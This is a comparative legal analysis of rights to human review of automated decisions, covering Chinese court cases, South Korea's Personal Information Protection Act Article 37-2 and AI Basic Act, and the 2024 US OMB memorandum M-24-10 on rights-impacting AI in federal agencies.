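The most useful court case on human review began when a user named Tang posted a little over 200 characters online about summer jobs and learning to drive. The platform's software classified the post as unlabelled AI writing, so the platform hid it and barred him from posting for a day. He appealed to the platform without success and then sued for breach of contract.

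The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Tang, as it recounts in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). The judges accepted that the platform could check posts for AI content. Normally an author should offer evidence of having written a text, such as a draft, but people don't keep drafts of quick online comments. The platform controlled both the detection software and the decision, so it had to explain why it thought the text came from AI, and it could not.

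The platform's human reviewers had also checked the post, looking for very obvious signs of human emotion. The judges found that this standard had no scientific basis and was not persuasive. They ordered the platform to restore the post and delete its record of the violation. The platform later withdrew its appeal, so the judgment stands.

Tang's case matters because the court examined the quality of the human check, not only whether one had taken place. A court could apply similar reasoning to an employee who approves refusals without reading them. However, the case rested on the platform's contract with its user, and the court's summary does not mention Article 24. Other courts might not require the same explanation from a bank.

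A ride-hailing customer had less success when he sued a platform under competition law. He had registered three phone numbers under his own name and found that the platform gave them different prices, waiting times and suggested services for the same journey. He made 48 simulated bookings and had a notary record them. The platform replied that the cheapest account had received a new-user discount.

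The trial court dismissed the claim because the customer had not proved harm to competition. On appeal, the judges held that the new-user discount was legitimate even if the platform dominated the market. They attributed the small differences in waiting time to traffic and found that the order of suggested services had not taken away his choice. He received no remedy, although the judges said he could try consumer protection and e-commerce law. The account in the Beijing collection comes from the city's lawyers' association and is sympathetic to the customer.

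Earlier price discrimination cases show a similar difficulty. In a Changsha case with a 2019 case number, the platform showed that its delivery fees changed over time, and the court found that orders placed at different times were not comparable. Wen and Zhu object that the platform should have had to explain why the fee changed. They contrast this with a 2021 Shaoxing case, in which the court treated a price far above the market rate as fraud. That approach helps with large overcharges, such as double the price for a hotel room, but not with small repeated ones, such as three yuan extra for lunch every day. These disputes began before or around the time Article 24 took effect, so they are weak evidence of how courts would apply it.

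In another case, a user asked a video platform for his viewing history on the day the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. The platform told him that it had no such function. It sent part of the history 107 days later, the day before the trial, mostly as links that he had to open one by one.

The court ordered the platform to supply about two months of missing records but rejected his other claims, finding that 107 days was not too late because the law sets no deadline. The appeal court upheld the ruling, though it criticised the platform's slow and mechanical handling of the request and made it pay the 300-yuan court fee. The case concerned viewing history, not an automated decision, but someone refused a loan might face the same delay when asking for the data behind their score.

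None of the eight cases in the Beijing Internet Court's collection concerns a refused loan or a gig worker's pay. Courts elsewhere may have decided such disputes. Authorities choose model cases to illustrate legal points, so these collections cannot show how common a kind of claim is or how often it succeeds.

### Why there is so little enforcement of the right to refuse

The pattern largely reflects regulators' focus on data collection, security, prices and working conditions, where one change by a platform can affect millions of people. Charles Chao Wang adds that the government wants large Chinese platforms to compete globally and therefore avoids burdening them too much. This explains the small number of fines better than it explains the campaigns, which put considerable pressure on the same platforms.

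In consumer disputes, the cost of suing and the difficulty of proof are a convincing explanation for why so few people sue. Few would make 48 notarised bookings to recover a small overcharge. Wen and Zhu propose that a customer should have to prove only that the platform collected her data and charged her a different price. The platform would then have to justify the difference, which is sensible because it holds the records. The law also lets prosecutors and certain consumer organisations sue when a company infringes many people's rights, which would spread the cost.

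These costs do less to explain why people don't sue over loans and welfare benefits, where an applicant may have a lot to gain. The weakness of the right itself probably matters more there. A lawyer would have good reason to advise against suing if one click by an employee may defeat the claim and winning may not oblige the bank to reconsider.

The government's use of automation may discourage claims against public bodies. Agencies would be enforcing a rule that limits their own systems. Xixin Wang writes that the mild consequences of the Henan health-code scandal left the impression that the law was more or less powerless against the state. However, the government's use of automation cannot explain why the right rarely appears in cases against private companies.

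Companies may settle some disputes privately. The video platform found some of its user's records only when the trial was about to start, which suggests that a lawsuit can produce concessions before a judgment. A bank might have an employee reconsider an application as soon as a customer threatens to sue. If so, people could be successfully using the right in cases that never become public. This is a guess, because there are no figures on how many people object to an automated decision or how many then get a decision from a person.

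### Enforcing the refused applicant's rights

The campaigns have helped the applicant in version B of the test case little, because the 2026 negative list covers delivery, travel and shopping platforms rather than banks. If the bank rejects her request for an explanation or a human decision, she can sue under the Personal Information Protection Law. She could cite Tang's case to argue that the bank controls the model and must explain the refusal, and that a check lasting under a minute is not convincing.

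But Tang had a contract with the platform, while a rejected loan applicant may have none with the bank. She also cannot easily copy the ride-hailing customer's experiment, since sending the bank 48 slightly different loan applications would look like fraud. Complaining to a regulator would cost her less, but the bank might receive only a warning.

In version A, she would have to sue the benefits agency, and according to Xixin Wang, hers would be the first such case in China. The agency would probably cite the employee's click, and the court would have no earlier judgment to help it decide whether the click was enough.

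## South Korea's right to refuse and its 2026 oversight duties

Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people reject an important decision that software made alone. In principle, the organisation must then drop the decision or have an employee process the case again. China's law gives a similar right to refuse but does not specify what must happen next.

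The exceptions to South Korea's right to refuse automated decisions probably exclude most of the people who would want to use it. The right does not apply if the organisation collected the person's data with their consent, for a contract or under a statute, nor does it apply to automated rulings by government agencies. Credit scoring has a separate, weaker rule. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of high-impact AI to arrange human supervision whether or not anyone objects to a decision.

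### The earlier right over credit scores

South Korean legislators dealt with credit first, adding Article 36-2 to the Credit Information Use and Protection Act in 2020. The article applies when a company evaluates a person's credit using only computers or similar equipment, with no employee taking part. The person can ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information behind it. They can also submit information in their favour, and ask the company to correct or delete data and recalculate the result.

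None of this requires an employee to look at her case. If her score is low because the records lack two years of bills she paid on time, she may only need to send in the receipts and have the software recalculate the score. But if the model marks down everyone in her line of work, recalculating will produce the same score. Brazil's automated reviews have the same weakness.

The company can also refuse her request. Baker McKenzie's list of grounds includes a legal obligation and cases where agreeing would make it difficult to establish or maintain a financial transaction. The second ground makes sense if someone asks a lender to delete data it needs for her loan, but the wording is loose enough to cover much more.

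Few people have asked for explanations. The National Assembly Research Service counted 36,224 requests to credit bureaus from 2018 to the first half of 2022, equal to just under 1% of the 3,809,069 inquiries people made about their own scores. People typically asked why they had been downgraded, how to improve their score, or why two bureaus had reached different results. The count starts before the 2020 amendment, so it does not measure the effect of Article 36-2 alone. It still suggests that only a small minority will use a right they must actively invoke, even when the result matters a great deal to them.

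### When software has decided alone

Article 37-2 extended rights of this kind beyond credit. Kim (2023) was a researcher at the privacy regulator but wrote *개정 개인정보 보호법에 관한 시론적 고찰* in a personal capacity. The paper attributes the article to a concern that profiling and automated decisions were increasing and that people risked losing control over their own information.

The article applies to a decision that an organisation makes by processing personal information "with a completely automated system" (as translated in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*), including systems that use AI. According to Chambers, the system must process the information without human intervention, and the organisation must then make a final decision that affects the person's rights or obligations.

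South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has explained what counts as human intervention. It consulted on a draft notice in May 2024 and issued the final notice that September, along with a guide. It adopted the guide on 26 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making*. The law firm Hwawoo (2024) told clients that, under the draft notice, a decision is fully automated unless a person with proper authority intervened in a substantive and meaningful way. The guide applies the same test, which the PIPC took from the European guidelines on the GDPR.

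South Korea's test for human involvement improves on China's Article 24, which has none. The South Korean law still covers a decision, at least in the regulator's view, if the employee reviewing it clicks to approve every output, or reads the application carefully but has no power to approve it. The test is less clear when an employee has full authority but spends only 40 seconds on the review.

The guide also covers multi-stage processes, using recruitment as an example. If an AI interview system rejects an applicant, that decision is fully automated, even if managers interview the candidates who get through. According to a 2023 report by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, 62% of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and 20% relied only on AI to screen applicants' documents.

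The example is hard to reconcile with the statute, although it is sensible, since a manager who interviews other candidates does not help an applicant whom software rejected in the first round. The GDPR concerns a *decision* based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 37-2 refers to a completely automated *system*. Legislators borrowed that phrase from the General Act on Public Administration, and the Ministry of Government Legislation, which interprets that Act, does not count a partly automated system as completely automated. If a court read Article 37-2 the same way, one human interview at the end could remove the rights of everyone the software had rejected. South Korean courts do not have to follow the PIPC's guide, and it is uncertain how much weight they would give it.

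### Which effects are significant

A person can refuse a fully automated decision only if it has a significant effect on her "right or duty". The PIPC's guide gives five factors for judging this:

1. whether the decision concerns someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights;
2. whether it takes away a right or makes the right impossible to use;
3. whether it imposes duties that the person could hardly accept;
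4. whether the restriction continues over time;
5. whether the person can return to her earlier position or avoid the effect.

When a delivery platform closes a courier's account, it affects her existing contract and she loses income every day, so the second, fourth and perhaps fifth factors favour her. A refused applicant is in a weaker position because she has no right to the job or the loan. The GDPR covers effects that are "similarly significant" to legal ones, so it can protect someone who suffers a serious practical setback. Critics point out that the South Korean wording could exclude the refused applicant.

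The answer will depend on how judges interpret the first factor. If fundamental rights include equal treatment or the freedom to choose an occupation, a rejection by a hiring system could easily qualify.

### What happens after a refusal

The Act's Enforcement Decree requires the organisation to publish a way to refuse a decision. This must be no harder to use than the method the organisation used to collect the person's data. For example, a company that takes applications through an app should not make applicants send a refusal by post.

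When a person refuses an automated decision, the organisation must either stop applying it or process the case again with human involvement, unless it has a compelling reason to do neither. It must tell the person the result in writing within 30 days. If it has good reason, it can extend this period twice, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 90 days.

The organisation appears to choose which measure to take. The decree simply lists the two, and the draft notice made suspending the decision the normal response and human reprocessing an alternative. Chambers describes human reprocessing slightly differently, as something the organisation does if the person asks. That reading would be better for applicants, but the decree's text does not clearly support it.

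The difference matters because suspending a decision helps only some people. Suspending the closure of the courier's account reopens it, so she can work again that evening. Suspending the rejection of a job application leaves the applicant without a decision. She needs someone to consider her application, which only human reprocessing provides. The decree does not require human reprocessing of automated refusals, though a regulator could reasonably insist on it.

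The decree does not require the employee who reprocesses the decision to have training, to be new to the case or to decide before seeing the software's answer. The PIPC would presumably expect the employee's involvement to be substantive and meaningful, as it does when it classifies the original decision. Otherwise an organisation could answer a refusal with a quick approval that would not have counted as human involvement the first time.

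An organisation can decline a request if it has legitimate grounds, such as a risk of unfairly harming another person's life, safety, property or other interests. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on PIPC standards for actions by personal information processors* explains that the draft notice required organisations to balance the disadvantage to the person against the benefit to themselves. Hwawoo's summary adds the interests of third parties. For example, a payment company might refuse to lift a block on an account that seems to be receiving stolen money because doing so would harm other customers. An organisation has an obvious incentive to overvalue its own interests, but it must at least give its reasons in writing and offer a procedure for objecting.

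### Explanation and review

The rights to an explanation and a review apply to more decisions than the right to refuse does, because they do not require the decision to have a significant effect. The table compares the three rights.

| Right | When it applies | What the organisation must do | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Significant effect on rights or duties, and no exception | Stop applying the decision, or reprocess it with human involvement | Only if the organisation chooses reprocessing |
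| Explanation | Any fully automated decision | Give the result, the main types of data used, the main criteria and the procedure | No |
| Review | Any fully automated decision | Consider the person's comments or new information and report the result | Not specified |

The explanation must be concise and meaningful. A list of every variable in a model would not help an applicant who wants to know whether her short work history or her address counted against her. If the decision had no significant effect, the organisation can refer the person to the general information it already publishes. Organisations therefore don't have to write individual explanations for trivial uses, such as an app that retouches photographs.

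A review lets a person add or correct information. Under the draft notice, the organisation then had to process the case again with the new data and reconsider the factors that affected the person. The decree does not prevent it from using the same software, so this right is closer to having a credit score recalculated than to getting a hearing before an employee.

Organisations must also publish a notice, normally on a website, saying that they make automated decisions and giving the purpose, the groups of people affected, the main types of data and the way to refuse or ask for an explanation. They must add details if they use sensitive data or information about children under 14. A South Korean company's notice will help only applicants who look for it, whereas Quebec's businesses have to tell each person by the time they announce the decision.

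Scholars who have compared Article 37-2 with the GDPR doubt that companies can always provide what the decree requires. Credit scores usually come from fairly simple models, so a bureau can identify the factors that lowered someone's score. A deep learning system may have billions of parameters, so finding the "main" type of information behind one decision can take a lot of extra computation. They also object that general published information is not enough to contest even a minor decision. The first objection is more serious, because the people with most at stake will often face the systems that are hardest to explain. This difficulty is also a reason for companies to choose simpler models for high-stakes decisions, as Canada's immigration department did for visitor visas.

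### How far the exceptions reach

Article 37-2 takes away the right to refuse when the organisation makes the decision under any of three provisions of Article 15, which lists the legal grounds for collecting personal information. Baker McKenzie spells them out:

- the person consented;
- a statute specifically provides for the processing, or the organisation cannot avoid it if it is to meet a legal obligation;
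- the organisation needs the information to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps at her request before making one.

The last of these is very wide. Someone who applies for a loan, an insurance policy or a job is asking the organisation to take steps towards a contract. Automated refusals in these fields are the standard example of a decision that needs a human check, yet an organisation can often argue that the applicant lost the right to object by applying.

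South Korea's consent exception is also broader than the GDPR's, which requires explicit consent to the automated decision itself. Under Article 15 of the South Korean Act, people consent to the collection and use of their information, and many do so without reading what that involves. According to PIPC figures from 2023, 62.2% of the public did not read privacy notices in detail, partly because the notices were hard to understand.

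Two South Korean law firms describe the exceptions more narrowly. In Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024), Yulchon explains that people lose the right to refuse if they were clearly told in advance, in a consent form, contract or explicit legal provision, that software would decide. Shin & Kim (2024) says the same. On this reading, an old consent form that mentions only "processing your application" does not remove the right. This is fairer, and it gives the exception a rationale, since the person had a chance to apply elsewhere. But Article 37-2 does not mention advance notice, and an organisation can meet the requirement by adding a paragraph to its form.

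At least one company, JOBDA, added such a paragraph within weeks. It sells employers an AI aptitude test for job applicants. Its April 2024 release notes describe changes to the consent form and privacy policy that applicants see, including a definition of automated decisions, the information a system might collect and the applicants' rights. The new terms also state that applicants have no right to an explanation of a decision that involved human intervention. JOBDA also improved a feature that sends rejected applicants their test results. The notes do not show how any employer uses the test, but the forms now cover both of the main ways to avoid Article 37-2, consent and human involvement.

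The right to refuse is strongest when an organisation has obtained someone's data without dealing with them. For example, South Korean law lets companies automatically collect some public information from websites and, in some cases, use a conversation with the consent of only one participant. If a company uses such data to make an automated decision about someone, that person may be able to refuse the decision but is also the least likely to know about it.

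When a company relies on consent or a contract to make an automated decision, EU law still requires it to let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. South Korean law entitles the person in that situation only to an explanation and a review, neither of which has to involve a human. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the two laws.

### Automated rulings by public agencies

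The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011) counts public institutions as controllers, and its Article 4 gives everyone a general right to refuse a fully automated decision or ask for an explanation of it. But Article 37-2 excludes an "automatic disposition" by an administrative authority under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration. A disposition is a binding official act, such as granting a permit, imposing a fine or rejecting a benefit claim.

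The exclusion is part of the definition of an automated decision, so it applies to the whole article. If an agency's software rejects a claim, the claimant has neither the right to refuse the decision nor the right to an explanation under Article 37-2. An applicant who consented to a company's automated decision still has the right to an explanation.

Article 20 also protects people by letting an agency issue fully automated dispositions only where a statute allows it and the agency has no discretion. Software could therefore reject a claim because the claimant is two years below a fixed age limit, but not on an assessment of how serious her circumstances are. If the software rejected her because of an error in the agency's records, she would still have to use the ordinary appeal for that benefit or go to court. Some Chinese scholars want similar limits in China.

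Researchers are still studying how judges should handle such cases. Heo (2024) examined judicial review of AI-based dispositions in *인공지능에 근거한 행정처분에 대한 사법심사이론 연구*, a study for a research institute under the Supreme Court. PIPC (2026) has since issued guidelines on practical privacy measures for public bodies that adopt AI, but these guidelines cannot restore a right that the Act excludes.

The exclusion means that version A of the test case, the refused benefit, falls outside Article 37-2 almost regardless of what the employee did. If no employee took part and a statute allowed the automation, the refusal is an excluded disposition. If the employee's confirmation was substantive, the decision was not automated. The applicant could argue that Article 37-2 applies only if the employee's check was nominal and the agency had no statutory authority to automate. Even then, the applicant's better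 argument would be that the refusal was unlawful from the start.

### A right or a prohibition

Article 37-2 lets organisations automate decisions unless someone objects. European data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although it too is worded as a right. They give two main reasons. Consenting to an automated decision and also objecting to it would be contradictory. And if an objection always led to human intervention, there would be little point in the GDPR separately promising it when an exception applies.

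Neither reason applies to South Korea. A borrower who lets a bank use her salary records has not thereby consented to an automated decision, so she can consistently object when software alone turns her down. A South Korean organisation can respond to her objection by suspending the decision, without involving an employee. The text therefore creates a right to object, and no court or agency has authoritatively read it as a ban.

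Scholars who accept this reading still argue that a ban would be better policy. Like Green, they doubt that people can rely on a right they must invoke themselves, and they add that the Act requires individuals to prove they meet the conditions for refusing. The usual objection is that a ban would burden businesses and slow innovation. The scholars answer that Article 37-2 covers so few decisions that banning them would have little of either effect.

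That answer also weakens their case, because if the article covers few decisions, banning them would protect few people. Most refused applicants would gain more from an amendment that kept a right to human involvement even after they had consented or while they were entering into a contract, as the GDPR does. A prohibition would then be worth its drawbacks for decisions that people cannot realistically notice.

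### Human supervision under the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, in December 2024. Chung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explain that the Act relies on the Personal Information Protection Act for questions about personal data and leaves the scope and method of many duties to later rules. The Act therefore adds to Article 37-2 without fixing its shortcomings.

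The Act's strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields. The fields include:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities;
- healthcare and medical devices;
- transport;
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations;
- decisions with a major effect on someone's rights or duties, such as hiring and loan screening;
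- public agencies' decisions about services, such as whether someone qualifies;
- the assessment of school pupils.

This list covers both versions of the test case, and it includes the government decisions that Article 37-2 leaves out. It applies whether or not the person consents. The definition doesn't contain the word "completely", so a system that advises an employee could in principle qualify. Whether it does depends on how seriously the science ministry thinks the system affects people. If the ministry decided that an employee's final approval made the effect minor, companies could again avoid the duties by adding a nominal reviewer.

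An operator of high-impact AI must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise it, and keep records of these measures. The duty is to supervise the system as a whole, so a supervisor could comply by watching error rates and stopping a model that had begun to reject far more applicants than usual, without reading any applications. This oversight can catch a fault that no single applicant would notice, such as a software update that misreads every payslip from one employer, but it does not give applicants a right to have the supervisor look at their cases.

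It is also unclear who must supervise. The duties fall on AI business operators, companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Someone who only receives such a product is a user. A software company that sells a hiring test is an operator. The employer that buys the test and uses it to reject applicants might count only as a user, even though the employer is the one who can overturn a rejection. Colorado and Canada place their main duties on the organisation that makes the decision, which is a better place for human review.

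The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. An operator that fails to supervise a system can be fined only if the science ministry investigates and orders it to correct the problem, and it disobeys. The ministry can fine an operator without first issuing an order if it fails to tell users in advance that a service uses high-impact AI. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so companies had no reason to expect one before late January 2027.

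### Enforcement up to December 2026

The privacy regulator can already impose fines under Article 37-2. According to Hwawoo, an organisation that fails to take the required measures and so infringes someone's rights can be fined up to 30 million won. Quebec's maximum penalty for similar failures is hundreds of times higher. For a large South Korean bank, the maximum fine would be less than the cost of employing one reviewer for a year.

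South Korea is making penalties for other privacy breaches much heavier. In July 2026 the government described a policy of charging companies up to 10% of turnover for grave or repeated violations, with reductions for those that invest in security or report incidents quickly (inews24, 2026). This gives companies much more reason to protect databases from hackers than to reconsider automated refusals, unless the PIPC comes to treat repeated failures to reconsider them as grave.

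The PIPC's publicised checks have concerned other matters:

| Date | What the regulator did | Link to automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Inspected AI services and recommended better protection of training data and clearer notice that people review users' input | None; the people were reading users' data, not reviewing decisions |
| July 2026 | Included recruitment platforms in its assessment of privacy policies | Indirect; these companies hold CVs and salary data |
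| September 2026 | Told five companies to improve how they handle privacy requests | Indirect; refusing a decision also begins with a request |
| November 2026 | Confirmed that six services had kept the safeguards agreed before launch | None reported |

In the September case, the PIPC followed up on companies that had done badly in the previous year's assessment of privacy policies. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026) reports that the AI company Wrtn Technologies had not answered an inquiry about privacy rights. Tesla Korea had replied to Korean users in English, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had replied in Chinese. The PIPC also criticized how the local representatives of OpenAI and Nike handled complaints. It issued recommendations for improvement. A right to refuse an automated decision has little value if the company does not reply, or replies in a language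 the applicant cannot read.

*이력서·연봉 정보 쌓인 HR 플랫폼, 개인정보 관리 시험대 올랐다* (Park, 2026) attributes the recruitment platforms' inclusion on the July list mainly to past data leaks and worries about foreign buyers moving data abroad. An assessor who reads a platform's privacy policy could also check whether it discloses automated screening and explains how applicants can refuse an automated rejection. That would be an easy way to start enforcing Article 37-2, because the assessor would not need a complaint.

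The November check covered six services whose developers had asked the PIPC to review their plans before launch. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that all six had kept to the agreed safeguards, and that one had cut the time it stored its main personal data by more than 75%. Companies that volunteer for a review are likely to be more careful than average, so this is weak evidence about other companies.

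None of these actions tested whether an organisation had suspended an automated decision that someone refused, or given it to an employee. The PIPC may have settled individual complaints about automated decisions without publicising them. The wide exceptions could also explain a lack of cases, since an applicant who signed a consent form may have no right for the regulator to enforce. A fine from the science ministry for poor supervision of high-impact AI would have been surprising during the grace period.

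### The refused loan

In version B of the test case, the bank's software sends the refusal by itself. Baker McKenzie notes that, for credit evaluation, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence over Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. The applicant can therefore ask why her score was low, submit her payslips and have the score recalculated, but the bank can handle all of this by computer.

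She might argue that the Credit Information Act governs the calculation of her score, while the decision not to lend is a separate automated decision that she can refuse under Article 37-2. The argument is reasonable, since a bank also considers other factors, such as its own lending limits. But the bank would reply that the contract exception applies because she had asked it to take steps towards a loan contract. Her best chance would be the narrower reading of that exception, if nothing in the application had clearly warned her that software would decide.

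Even if she won, the bank could stop applying its refusal, which would leave her with an open application and no loan. If it reprocessed the application instead, an employee would have to take part, and she should hear the result within 30 days, or 90 at most.

If an employee confirmed the original refusal in under a minute, the bank could say that the decision was not fully automated. The applicant could then also lose her right to an explanation in South Korea, although she could still ask for one in China. Under the PIPC's test, the bank would have to show that the employee had authority to approve the loan and had intervened substantively. An employee who saw only the score probably did not intervene substantively. The Credit Information Act refers more simply to evaluation without employees, so the bank could argue that one click by an employee is enough to avoid that Act.

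The AI Basic Act may apply whether or not the employee took part, because loan screening is one of the listed fields. If the bank built the model itself and offers loans through it, the bank is probably an operator and must have someone supervise the system. The applicant could report a lack of supervision to the science ministry, which could order the bank to correct it. The order would not require the bank to reopen her application.

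## The 2024 US rules for rights-impacting AI in federal agencies

In March 2024, the US government told federal agencies to give people access to a human reviewer, and where practicable a way to opt out, when AI was a main basis for an important decision about them. The rules covered decisions made with AI assistance as well as fully automated ones, so having an employee approve each result did not exempt an agency. But most of the duties had exceptions, and the public could not enforce any of them. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, though most of the AI uses they had identified as affecting rights or safety received extra time.

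### From the AI Bill of Rights to a binding memorandum

The idea came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Its fifth principle called for human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and quickly reach a person who can correct a mistake. In sensitive fields such as criminal justice and health, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect.

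One of the Blueprint's examples shows why access to a person may not be enough. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. Even after she tracked down the cause, the doctors were afraid to override the system. The Blueprint therefore called for training against automation bias, and for agencies and companies to ensure that a reviewer's correction reached every part of the system and undid the consequences of the original error.

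The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made part of it binding on federal agencies. OMB, part of the president's executive office, prepares the budget and sets rules for how agencies manage themselves. It issues many of these rules as memoranda from its director to agency heads. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, is the memorandum on AI. Shalanda Young, then the director, signed it under the authority of two statutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

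M-24-10 bound nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators and government corporations. It did not cover national security systems, and its human review rules did not apply to intelligence agencies. It also did not bind companies or state governments, and federal agencies did not have to require its safeguards as a condition of grants. This left a large gap in welfare programs, because state agencies decide claims for unemployment insurance and food assistance.

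Someone whose application an agency refused could not sue to enforce the memorandum. Young wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Like Canada's Directive, it was an instruction from one part of the government to another. The applicant could still appeal through the benefit programme or ask a court to overturn the refusal on other legal grounds. Only the government could act on a missing human review. Its main sanction was that an agency had to stop using AI that did not comply.

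### Rights-impacting AI and the "principal basis" test

The duties applied to two overlapping classes of AI, safety-impacting and rights-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, and that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
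2. equal opportunities, including access to education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs;
3. access to critical government services, such as healthcare and social services.

The memorandum did not define "principal basis". If officers refuse nearly everyone whose score is below a threshold, the score is clearly a principal basis for those refusals. Software that turns a scanned payslip into text is not a principal basis. A score that an officer weighs against four other factors may or may not be one.

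OMB reduced the uncertainty by listing uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including risk assessments in immigration and policing and decisions about loans, hiring, firing and eligibility for critical government services. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a lower bar than serving as a principal basis. An agency's chief AI officer could remove a listed use by determining that it did not meet the definition. The officer had to base the determination on a documented assessment of the particular system, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

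The definition of AI excluded software that only follows rules written by people. An agency could therefore use a points formula drafted by officials to refuse thousands of claims without triggering any of these duties. Canada's Directive can cover such a formula.

### What the agency owed people

Five of the required practices involved people directly. The first two applied to both classes of AI, and the other three applied only to rights-impacting AI.

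| Practice | What the agency had to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Train and assess staff so that they could interpret the output and resist automation bias | Frequency "determined by the agency" |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight | A fail-safe instead, if immediate intervention was "not practicable" |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Tell the person, give a way to contact the agency and explain any right to appeal | "Consistent with applicable law and governmentwide guidance" |
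| Human consideration and remedy | Have a person consider an appeal in good time | "Where practicable"; a remedy only "if appropriate" |
| Opt-out | Offer a convenient and prominent way to choose a human alternative | "Where practicable"; not for AI used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime |

The oversight rule was weaker than Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision, because each US agency chose which decisions its AI could not make alone. An agency could in principle have concluded that none of its benefit refusals needed an employee's involvement beforehand.

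Human consideration was review on request. Agencies could use an existing appeal process, which was sensible because a second one would confuse people and cost more. The rules set no deadline beyond "timely" and did not require the reviewer to be new to the case. If the law or practical obstacles prevented an appeal, the agency had to create another form of human oversight of the AI, which might catch a faulty model but would not necessarily give the applicant a hearing.

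Agencies had to give the notice after the use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits. They also had to tell people likely to be affected that a service relied on AI, if possible before the AI took an action with a significant impact. This earlier notice gave people a chance to use the opt-out. The memorandum did not create a new right to an explanation, but agencies had to honour any existing right to one.

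The fraud exception removed the opt-out from one of the uses that had done the most damage. Two of the Blueprint's examples came from unemployment insurance, including a fraud detection system that wrongly flagged people, who then lost wages and tax refunds without any human review. The exception has a good reason, since fraudsters could otherwise opt out of detection. But losing the opt-out makes the right to human consideration more important, and M-24-10 kept that right for people whom the software wrongly accused.

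### Waivers and extensions

An agency that could not comply had two ways to keep using a system. One was a non-renewable extension from OMB of up to one year for a particular use of AI. The agency had to apply by 15 October 2024, explain why it could not meet the deadline, describe how it would limit the risks in the meantime and present a plan for complying.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more practices for a specific system without OMB's approval. The officer first had to find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A waiver had no fixed end date, but the officer had to certify it every year. The officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative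 would be less fair or would cause the agency "undue hardship".

The first of these extra grounds is more reasonable than it may look, because sending people to caseworkers who are more biased than a model could harm them. "Undue hardship" is much looser, because running a manual process alongside an automated one is almost always a burden.

### Compliance by January 2025

The first problems appeared in the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by late September 2024. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found plans from only 31 of 50 agencies. Many of the plans repeated the memorandum's requirements without explaining how the agency would apply them to actual systems.

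Agencies then had to list their AI uses in public inventories. By 16 December they had reported more than 1,700, of which 227 were rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB had granted extensions for 206 of the 227, or 91%. It considered the agencies' reasons, their plans for reducing the risks, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services. The deadline therefore forced few of the listed systems to comply or shut down, though the inventories might omit systems that agencies had already abandoned.

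The total kept growing as agencies sent in late entries. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* counted 2,133 uses on 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office, and 351 of them affected rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 351 and the Department of Justice had 124, together more than three-quarters. The 206 extensions come from the December count, so dividing them by 351 would understate how common extensions were.

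An agency with an extension could still have completed some of the required work. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that as of mid-December, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Yet these were among the practices for which agencies most often sought extensions. One likely explanation is that agencies applied in October and finished some of the work before the December count.

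Agencies had made less progress on human review. Martorana reported that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing, opting out or both. Some agencies without such a process may have decided that it was not practicable, in which case they could have complied without offering anyone a human alternative.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which uses AI in immigration enforcement and airport security, seemed to be further ahead. FedScoop reported that its chief AI officer approved each use and issued no waivers, and that OMB gave the department only five short extensions. But this record depends partly on which systems DHS counted as affecting rights or safety. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticised the department for defining those effects narrowly, which reduced the scrutiny its systems received.

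### Should the safeguards cover tools that assist?

The best-developed criticism of the rules is that they suit software that makes decisions on its own better than the tools agencies mostly use. Martin, Surani and colleagues made this argument about benefits decisions in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024). They described possible tools ranging from software that reads scanned forms, through software that checks draft decisions for errors or flags suspicious claims, to systems that decide claims without human involvement.

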